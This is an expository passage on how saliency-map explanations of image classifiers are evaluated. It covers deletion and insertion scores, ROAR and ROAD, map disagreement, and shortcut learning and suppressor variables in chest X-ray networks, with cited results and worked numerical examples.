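Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two scores. For the deletion score, a program sets pixels to a constant value a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability of the class after each step until nothing of the image is left. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because the probability should collapse early. For the insertion score, the program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, again starting with the highest-ranked. Here a larger area is better. (Neither area has anything to do with the AUC that grades a classifier.)

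Suppose an X-ray consists of four regions of equal size. The network's probability of pneumonia is 0.1, plus 0.6 if region A is visible, plus 0.2 if region B is visible. Regions C and D have no effect. The table gives the probability after each removal.

| Order of removal | None | One | Two | Three | All | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Random (average) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
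| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so it adds a quarter of the average of the probabilities before and after it. The total for the first row is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.25. This score means little by itself because it also depends on how confident the network was at the start. Here it is good because a random order scores 0.50.

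Petsiuk and colleagues prefer these scores to measuring overlap with outlined objects, because a network may recognise a car by the road under it. They used the scores to test their own method, RISE. It covers random combinations of regions thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. On a 50-layer network for photographs, RISE had the lowest deletion score, at 0.108, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for the sliding square. It also had the highest insertion score, at 0.727, compared with 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.662 for the sliding square. RISE did best on both tests, but it builds its maps by blacking out parts of the image and recording the probability, which is very close to what the deletion test does.

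Insertion and deletion don't always favour the same map. For example, the network for two hazy lungs scores an image by the larger of the two amounts of haze. We can divide the image into the left lung, the right lung and two background regions. One map ranks both lungs first, while another ranks the left lung first and the right lung last. Both get an insertion result of 0.875, because restoring the left lung brings back the whole score. On deletion, the first map gets 0.375 and the second gets 0.875, because the score doesn't drop until both lungs are removed.

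The sharpness of a map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion, where they bring in useful secondary detail. The comparison in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) fits this. On a large set of photographs, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50 against 0.28 for DeepLIFT, but DeepLIFT had the better deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044.

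### An image with holes

The main objection to these tests is that an image with missing pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the holes themselves may change the network's output. Wang and colleagues say that removing pixels adds noise, which makes it hard to tell whether the noise or the lost information caused the drop.

Petsiuk and colleagues recognised that restoring an oval area on a plain canvas may lead the network to predict "balloon". They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For the deletion test, they still replace pixels with a constant colour. A good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring the patch would hardly change the prediction.

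Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information about the class. Lost information explains at most about 13 points of the first network's 76-point drop, and the rest came from the images' unfamiliar look.

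### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues made this retraining step into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

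Removing the pixels that a good map highlights should lower accuracy a lot, because those pixels contain the information needed to classify the images. Hooker and colleagues compared this with removing random pixels and with removing the edges found by a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the network to choose the pixels. They repeated the training five times for each setting. The table shows accuracy (%) after removing 90% of the pixels, on sets of bird, food and general photographs.

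| Pixels removed | Birds | Food | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| VarGrad on the plain gradient | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal on all three sets, and worse than the edge detector. The differences were small when fewer pixels were removed. With 10% removed from the general photographs, guided backpropagation was slightly better than random, at 72.3% against 72.7%.

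Averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help the gradient or Integrated Gradients. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares. Unlike SmoothGrad, neither lets positive and negative gradients cancel. That explains only a little of the gain, though, since squaring a single gradient map, which also removes the sign, made it only slightly better than random.

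### A retrained network is another network

ROAR measures how accurate a new network can be without the removed pixels, but the map was meant to explain the original network. Suppose both lungs are hazy in every pneumonia case and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left lung. When those pixels are removed, the new network learns to use the right lung and is just as accurate, so the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that such redundancy can make a good map score badly. They measure accuracy at several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop once all the redundant evidence is gone.

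Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data shows how far the original and retrained models can differ. The data had 16 inputs, of which only four depended on the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed these 12 without retraining, but when they retrained the model, as ROAR does, it held until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that only ROAR detects the bad ranking. However, all 16 inputs share a common disturbance, and their least-squares model gives weight to the 12 inputs to subtract it, so the original model did depend on them. ROAR showed only that a new model can do without them.

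*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, a clue the old one never had. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the object's side, and a retrained network can predict the label from the hole's position. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good map scores badly.

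To find out how much the holes reveal in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, which record where pixels were removed and contain nothing else from the photograph. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

### Filling the holes from their surroundings

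Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes so that a network can't easily find them. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

x = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours each have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets a brightness of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot the unnaturally smooth result.

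Two versions of the test agree more closely when removed pixels are filled in from their neighbours instead of with a constant value. One version removes the most important pixels first, and a method scores well if accuracy falls. The other removes the least important first, and a method scores well if accuracy stays high. With a constant fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two versions across eight methods was −0.01, so a method's rank in one did not help predict its rank in the other. For example, Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image was the worst of four related methods in one version and the best in the other. Filling from the neighbours raised the correlation to 0.61.

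The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with a constant fill. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The objection about the second network no longer applies either, because ROAD tests the original.

A correlation of 0.61 still allows considerable disagreement. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of it may be legitimate, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at finding the decisive ones. Filling from the surroundings can also fail on medical images. In the collapsed-lung example, the evidence is a wide, even, dark area, so filling a hole in the middle with the surrounding darkness restores the evidence.

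### The advantage of a blob

Neither ROAR nor ROAD accounts for the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of 200 bird species. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when half of the pixels had been removed at random, and 28% when a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area had been removed. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. The rectangle would therefore look like a much better explanation than the scattered pixels, even though both were chosen without using the network.

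Scattered pixels are the easiest for a network to do without, because their neighbours carry nearly the same information. Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread over the image. Part of VarGrad's large lead over random pixels in the ROAR table may therefore come from the shape of its maps, and a random blob would be a fairer control.

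Song and colleagues tested this by blurring finished maps. Blurring a map can't add any information about the network, so it shouldn't improve the result of a sound test. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, a standard blur improved the ROAR result 76 times, and an alternative that spreads each local maximum did so 74 times. For ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76. Some improvements were small, and Grad-CAM's maps, which are already smooth, showed no clear pattern. Without any blurring, the smoothness of a method's maps predicted 82% to 95% of the variation in its ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the amount removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

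A two-pixel example shows why this can happen. Suppose the label always equals the first pixel, the second pixel is noise, and half of the networks rely on the first pixel and half on the second. An accurate map marks the pixel its network relies on, so deleting the marked pixel removes the information about the label only half the time. If a map always marks the first pixel, deleting the marked pixel removes that information every time. This map gets a better ROAR score even though it contains no information about any network. A map scores well on ROAR by marking the pixels that predict the label in the data, which may not be the ones a given network uses.

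### Seven methods on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much such choices matter on a medical task. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and ran deletion and insertion tests of seven methods on 116 scans. They removed patches in steps of 5% and either filled them with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or left them out of the attention computation, which a transformer allows. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for four of the rankings. Gradient attention rollout is a version of rollout that uses the gradient of the chosen class.

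| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Patch left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no map does much better than random, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. When the network leaves the patches out instead, HiResCAM beats random by 0.095 and Grad-CAM by 0.176. Testing with black patches alone would therefore have suggested that none of these maps has much to do with the network. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the difference to the unnatural look of the fixed colours, and they recommend leaving patches out. That avoids artificial brightness values, but a network trained only on complete images may still behave oddly when patches are missing.

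The ranking of Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout also depends on the fill and on which part of the curve is considered. Rollout leads 0.110 to 0.117 over the first 30% of removals, while Grad-CAM leads 0.637 to 0.621 on insertion. These gaps are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, so the two methods are probably about equally good on this network.

The treatment of classes had a larger effect. Raw attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues also made class-free versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. This changed Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336, clearly better than the 0.407 of plain last-layer attention, to 0.475, which is clearly worse than attention and close to random. HiResCAM's score barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421.

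Poolpol and colleagues mention that the outcome can also depend on the size of the patches and on whether one follows the probability of the predicted class or the true one, but they didn't vary either. The choice of class could matter a good deal here, because the network was right on only 57% of the scans. One method, GMAR, also gets a deletion score of 0.412 in one comparison and 0.445 in another, under what appear to be the same conditions. This discrepancy is as large as many of the differences between methods.

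### Images with a known answer

In all of these tests, researchers have to guess what the network uses. They can instead build images in which only one part can determine the label. A network that classifies such images accurately must be using that part, so researchers can check whether the map highlights it.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made a dataset of this kind called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for every class. They trained networks on these images, some normally and some adversarially, and looked at their plain gradient maps. The normally trained networks' maps highlighted both the digit and the uninformative square, while the adversarially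 trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

They call the cause feature leakage. The gradient for one image marks the places where the evidence is in that image and also the places where it is in other images of the dataset. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let the digit block have the value 1 for one class and −1 for the other, let the uninformative block always be 0, and let the score be

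S = top + bottom

This classifier labels every image correctly, but its gradient is always (1, 1), so the map colours both blocks equally. Shah and colleagues prove that the same thing happens on a simplified version of BlockMNIST in very wide networks with one hidden layer.

In the linear example, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since a digit-like change in the empty block would change the score, but it does not show which block produced this score. Gradient times input gives (1, 0) when the digit is on top and has the value 1, which is the answer most viewers want. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against reading plain gradients as attributions, and weaker evidence that they misrepresent the network. Adversarial training probably helps because it penalises a network for responding to small changes in a block without a digit, but the cleaner heat map again describes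 a different network from the original.

Shah and colleagues also wanted to know whether this happens with ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the right answer. They modified ROAR to compare two retrained networks. One sees only the top-ranked pixels of each image and the other only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels:

DiffROAR = accuracy with top pixels − accuracy with bottom pixels

A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means that the pixels ranked as unimportant were more useful than those ranked as important. For simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the gradient did well at every level. Across four datasets, however, Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks can fail the test badly, while those of adversarially trained networks pass it fairly consistently. DiffROAR also relies on retraining, so it has the same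 problems with mask shape and redundancy. The result is more believable because it agrees with BlockMNIST, which has neither problem.

A good result on constructed images doesn't establish whether a method works on a hospital's network either. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs also test methods against a known answer, and on them the plain gradient did concentrate on the object that decided the label. Whether a method passes such a test depends on how the images are built and what the network learned from them.

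### When maps disagree

Different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, mostly in technology and finance. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs, but they didn't mind differences in the raw numbers, which they considered incomparable.

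Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two heat maps of 7 by 7 cells share three of their five strongest cells (k = 5), their agreement is 0.6. Two random maps would share about half a cell on average, for an agreement of 0.1. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only shared cells that have the same rank in both maps. If only one of the three does, rank agreement is 0.2, even though the two overlays may look rather similar.

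Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different kinds of models and data. The weak correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps on photographs is one example. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

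Training can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the training objective, so developers can set how much the methods agree. This makes the explanations less confusing for users, but it changes the network, and two methods can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is weak evidence that a heat map is correct when the methods compute it in mostly the same way, as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do.

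### When the tests disagree too

Test results don't settle which of several conflicting maps to trust, because different tests favour different methods. Guided backpropagation fails the weight-randomisation test, which the plain gradient passes, but beats the plain gradient when Binder and colleagues cover the marked regions. Under ROAR with 90% of pixels removed, both do worse than a random choice of pixels. Rong and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tomsett and colleagues found alarmingly low agreement even among tests that don't involve retraining.

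Some of these conflicts come from flaws in the tests, such as the constant fill. Others arise because the methods measure different things, so the first step is to check whether the maps use the same class, baseline and output (score or probability). If any of these differ, the maps may not conflict.

If the maps still disagree, a user with access to the network can test the highlighted regions directly, without deciding which method is best. Suppose one map marks a patch of lung and another marks a text label in the corner. The user covers the label with several fills in turn, such as black, the average brightness and an estimate from the surrounding pixels, and records the change in the class score each time. The user then does the same with rectangles of equal size and shape elsewhere in the image, to control for the effect of covering any region. If covering the label lowers the score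 by about 2 with every fill, and the control rectangles change it by 0.2 at most, the network depends on the label for this X-ray, whatever the first map shows. If neither the label nor the lung patch makes a difference when covered alone, the user should cover both together, since each may carry enough evidence by itself. If the result changes with the fill, the user has no good reason to trust either map on this image.

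## What does it mean when the map marks the shoulder instead of the lung?

Covering a region can confirm that the score depends on it. If the region is a shoulder or a corner of the film, the user still has to find out why. The network may have learned a shortcut, but the region might also contain real evidence of disease, help the network correct for noise in the lung, or be highlighted only because of how the method draws its map. The map looks the same in all these cases, although they call for different responses.

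### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on data from different hospitals. They had 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling program there also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

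This difference makes the hospital itself a strong clue. Suppose a program ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. About 91% of the X-rays with a pneumonia label come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without one come from NIH. If each X-ray with the label is paired at random with one without it, the program ranks the pneumonia case higher in 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of pairs. In another 25% or so, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The AUC is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

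The table gives the AUC for pneumonia of three networks, each tested on new X-rays from the hospitals in the column headings.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone (0.805 against 0.802, and 0.733 against 0.750). Most of its advantage on the pooled set must therefore come from ranking Mount Sinai's X-rays above NIH's, which doesn't help in Indiana. Its AUC there was 0.815, the best of the three networks, so pooling the data apparently did no harm, but 0.931 was a large overestimate of its performance there. The Indiana figures are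 uncertain because only 39 of those X-rays had a pneumonia label. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, Zech and colleagues drew five artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
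|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from familiar hospitals and the worse it tended to do on those from Indiana. This is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, and it doesn't depend on a heat map.

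### The metal token and the PORTABLE label

A network can exploit the hospital an X-ray came from only if it can recognise that hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. They then used the method of Zhou and colleagues to divide each map into 7 by 7 cells and calculate the probability of "NIH" that the network would give from each cell's evidence alone. Across 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells gave a probability of at least 95%, and no X-ray had fewer than 21 such cells. The corners contributed especially strongly.

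A map with three quarters of its cells lit up doesn't single out any location, so Zech and colleagues made a second version that shows only the most influential places. In each cell, they subtracted the other hospitals' scores from the NIH score, then subtracted the average over all cells. These maps marked a metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left or right. Zech and colleagues describe the token as being in the corner of the image and don't mention shoulders. But the shoulders often lie in the upper corners of a frontal chest X-ray, and a cell 32 pixels wide could cover both.

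The first version suggests that the network could still recognise the hospital if the token were covered, because most of the image reveals where it came from. Zech and colleagues suspect that this is due to subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process or compress their X-rays. A viewer who saw only the second version might conclude that covering the token would stop the network from recognising the hospital. Both versions explain the network that identifies hospitals, so they show which clues were available to the pneumonia network but not which ones it used.

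Zech made maps for disease predictions in a blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*. The value of each cell is

ln(p_cell / p_base)

where p_cell is the probability of the disease based on that cell and p_base is the disease's rate in the population. For pneumonia at a base rate of 1.2%, a cell that suggests 2.4% gets ln 2, or 0.69, and a cell that suggests 0.6% gets −0.69. Unlike Grad-CAM, this map keeps the evidence against the disease.

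For a patient with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the map marked the heart, but it also marked the edges of the image, the word PORTABLE and the "L" that a technician had placed at the patient's side. Zech thinks the network had learned that portable X-rays are more likely to show an enlarged heart, because technicians take them at the bedside of patients too sick to travel, many of whom have advanced heart disease. In a second patient, whose X-ray came from a regular scanner, the heart again counted in favour of the diagnosis, but the area around the marker counted against it.

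The pneumonia maps were less reassuring. For one X-ray, the network made a useful prediction, but the map did not attribute it to the visible disease. The network gave a 5% probability of pneumonia, which put the X-ray at the 97.5th percentile of the dataset. The suspicious findings were mainly in the lower half of the right lung, but the map gave negative values to two of the most worrying areas there. The strongest positive values were along the lower edges of the image.

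Zech's explanation is plausible, but it is based on a handful of maps, and the post doesn't report what happens when the label is covered. The NIH data don't record which X-rays are portable, so Zech couldn't measure how strongly portability correlates with each disease.

### Shoulders in the COVID-19 data

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) explicitly discuss the shoulders in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint of a 2021 paper. They copied how other groups had built their COVID-19 detectors, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and negative ones from NIH's collection of 112,120. Every systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated positive from negative images perfectly. The networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

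Part of such a loss could occur because "COVID-19 positive" means different things in the two datasets. Images in publications tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation, counting only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

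The maps were computed with expected gradients, using COVID-negative training images as baselines. Some highlighted the lungs, but the maps also frequently highlighted left-right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one COVID-positive X-ray the strongest colour was in the bottom corners, and in another the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

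The maps marked the shoulders and collarbones in positive images but not in negative ones. The shoulders tended to be right at the upper border in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. DeGrave and colleagues guessed that the network was responding to shoulders in the top corners. To test this, they moved the shoulder region of a negative X-ray up into the corners. The log odds of COVID-19, ln(p / (1 − p)), rose by 6.57. In a network with a sigmoid output, the log odds are the class score. A rise of 6.57 multiplies the odds by about 700, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into about 42%.

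Once the X-ray was altered, its map marked the shoulders, which it hadn't done before. As a control, DeGrave and colleagues moved 1,000 random patches of the same size into the same corners, and their p-value of 0.005 implies that only four of these raised the score more than the shoulders did. The network was therefore probably responding to the shoulder's position, which reflects how the patient was placed in front of the machine. The colour on the original map would have been equally consistent with an abnormality in the shoulder.

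The researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63 and the negative image's rose by 13.85. No random patch swap lowered the positive image's score as much. These results are for individual X-rays, but the general finding doesn't depend on a single training run. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers created and audited hundreds of networks to allow for random variation in training.

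DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second type of network to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the whiteness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often altered the markers and the borders of the image. The detectors reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class. This method doesn't depend on saliency, so its results are separate evidence for what the maps showed about markers and borders. But because it changes many things at once, it can't show how much each one matters.

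### A source tag on photographs of horses

Shortcuts of this kind also occur in ordinary photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a deep network with an older type of classifier on a standard set of 9,963 pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text at the edge. Maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation marked the tag for the older classifier, but the horse and rider for the deep network.

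Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's decision but barely changed the deep network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Both classifiers had excellent accuracy on the benchmark, so a shortcut in the data doesn't mean that a particular network uses it.

The deep network used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that a program had added to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the shortcut when they inspected maps by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output.

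### Evidence outside the organ, and colour in the wrong place

An off-target map doesn't always indicate a shortcut, because disease can leave signs outside the organ a viewer has in mind. Experts may also disagree on which regions are relevant. DeGrave and colleagues treat the outline of the heart as suspect, since radiologists don't routinely use it to assess COVID-19. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, however, includes the margins of the heart among the clinically relevant regions its maps marked.

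The method can also put colour in the wrong place because of Grad-CAM's coarse grid or its averaging. A coarse map can hide an off-target region too. In the multi-centre study, Grad-CAM often marked the lower lungs and heart margins, while a finer gradient map of the same network also marked monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

### Suppressors: useful pixels that say nothing about the disease

A network can also use a region because the region helps it to read another one. A suppressor is an input that has no statistical link with the disease but improves the prediction by cancelling noise elsewhere. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, restate an example that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. Pixel A contains a disease signal z, which is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, plus noise η.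 Pixel B contains only the same noise:

A = z + η

B = η

S = A − B = z

For instance, A could be a patch of lung, B a patch of shoulder, and η the variation in exposure that makes a whole film brighter or darker.

| Patient | Noise η | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ill | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Healthy | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1 |

Pixel A alone ranks the healthy patient above the second ill one, but A − B classifies every patient correctly. B alone doesn't predict the disease, because exposure is unrelated to it.

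The gradient of the score is 1 for A, in the lung, and −1 for B, in the shoulder. A map of absolute values colours both equally strongly, so a viewer may suspect a shortcut in a sound classifier. A signed map shows B as negative, but a shortcut such as a label that is common on healthy patients' films would also be negative, so the sign can't rule one out.

In a more general version, the noise in A and B is related but not identical. If c is the correlation between the two, and s_A and s_B are their standard deviations, the best linear classifier weights the pixels in the ratio

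w_B / w_A = −c · s_A / s_B

With a correlation of 0.8 and noise twice as strong in A as in B, the ratio is −1.6. The shoulder would then be brighter on the map than the lung.

Deletion tests also assign importance to the suppressor. Setting B to 0 for the second ill patient changes the score from 1 to −0.5, which gives the wrong answer. Wilming and colleagues show that B gets some importance whenever the noise is correlated, if importance is measured by how much accuracy drops after removing a feature or shuffling its values between images. Covering the shoulder therefore can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut.

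The problem affects many methods. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a proof by Kindermans and colleagues that, for linear models, the scores from gradient-based techniques and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the classifier's weights, including the weight on B. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on artificial data with known informative features, and many did poorly when suppressors were present.

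Whether these maps are wrong depends on what a map is for. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, and by that definition any colour on B is an error. If a map is meant to be faithful to the network, colour on B is correct, because the network uses B. Viewers go wrong when they infer from a faithful map that the shoulder must be associated with the disease.

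For linear classifiers, Haufe and colleagues fix this by replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the score, computed over many images. In the example, the covariance is 1 for A and 0 for B, so B, the suppressor, disappears from the map. For a deep network, it is more practical to test whether the suspect region can predict the disease by itself. A shortcut can, while a suppressor does no better than chance.

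Repeatedly copying the region from one patient's image to another's also helps. If B is a shortcut, copying it from ill patients into healthy patients' images will usually raise the score. If B is a suppressor, the effect has no consistent direction. Copying the first ill patient's B into the healthy patient's image lowers the score from −1 to −1.7, while copying the second's raises it to 1.3. A single swap is weak evidence, because exchanging a suppressor between two images always raises one score and lowers the other, and in half of all pairs the healthy patient's score rises. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap is convincing partly because they also found that the markers differed consistently between the positive and negative sources.

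### Covering the labels on limb X-rays

Paul Yi and collaborators tested how well a network could classify X-rays from their labels alone, in a study described in Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*. They used 40,561 X-rays of the upper limb to train three networks to tell normal from abnormal images. One network was given the original X-rays, one was given them with a black box over each label, and one was given only the labels. A radiologist then inspected each network's heat maps for 500 test images.

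| Training images | AUC | What the heat maps emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | Labels, in 89% of maps |
| Labels covered | 0.857 | Anatomy such as bones, in 91% of maps |
| Labels only | 0.638 | |

The AUC of 0.638 shows that the labels carried some information about which X-rays were abnormal, so they were not merely suppressors. But it is far below the original network's 0.844, so that network must have got much of its performance from the anatomy, even though 89% of its maps emphasised the labels. The brightest area on a map can therefore contribute only a modest part of a network's accuracy.

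Covering the labels slightly improved accuracy, so developers had no reason to leave them visible. But as with remove-and-retrain, a new network was trained on the altered images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the original network relied on the labels. To find that out, one would run the original network, without retraining it, on test images with the labels covered.

### Hiding the lungs altogether

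In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of this kind, but hid the anatomy instead of the suspect region. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish dataset and made five versions of each: the full image, the image without the lungs, the lungs alone, and two versions in which a rectangle around the lungs replaced their exact outline. They trained a network on each version and tested each network on all five.

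The network trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, when the test images showed no lungs. When the images showed only the lungs, its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. When they showed everything inside the rectangle, its AUC was 0.91.

The low figure for isolated lungs is weaker evidence than the high figure for images without lungs. Isolated lungs on a blank background look unlike any training image, which could make a network that normally uses the lungs less accurate. Images without lungs look just as strange, but that can't explain why the network still ranked so many of them correctly. It must have used information about effusion from outside the lungs.

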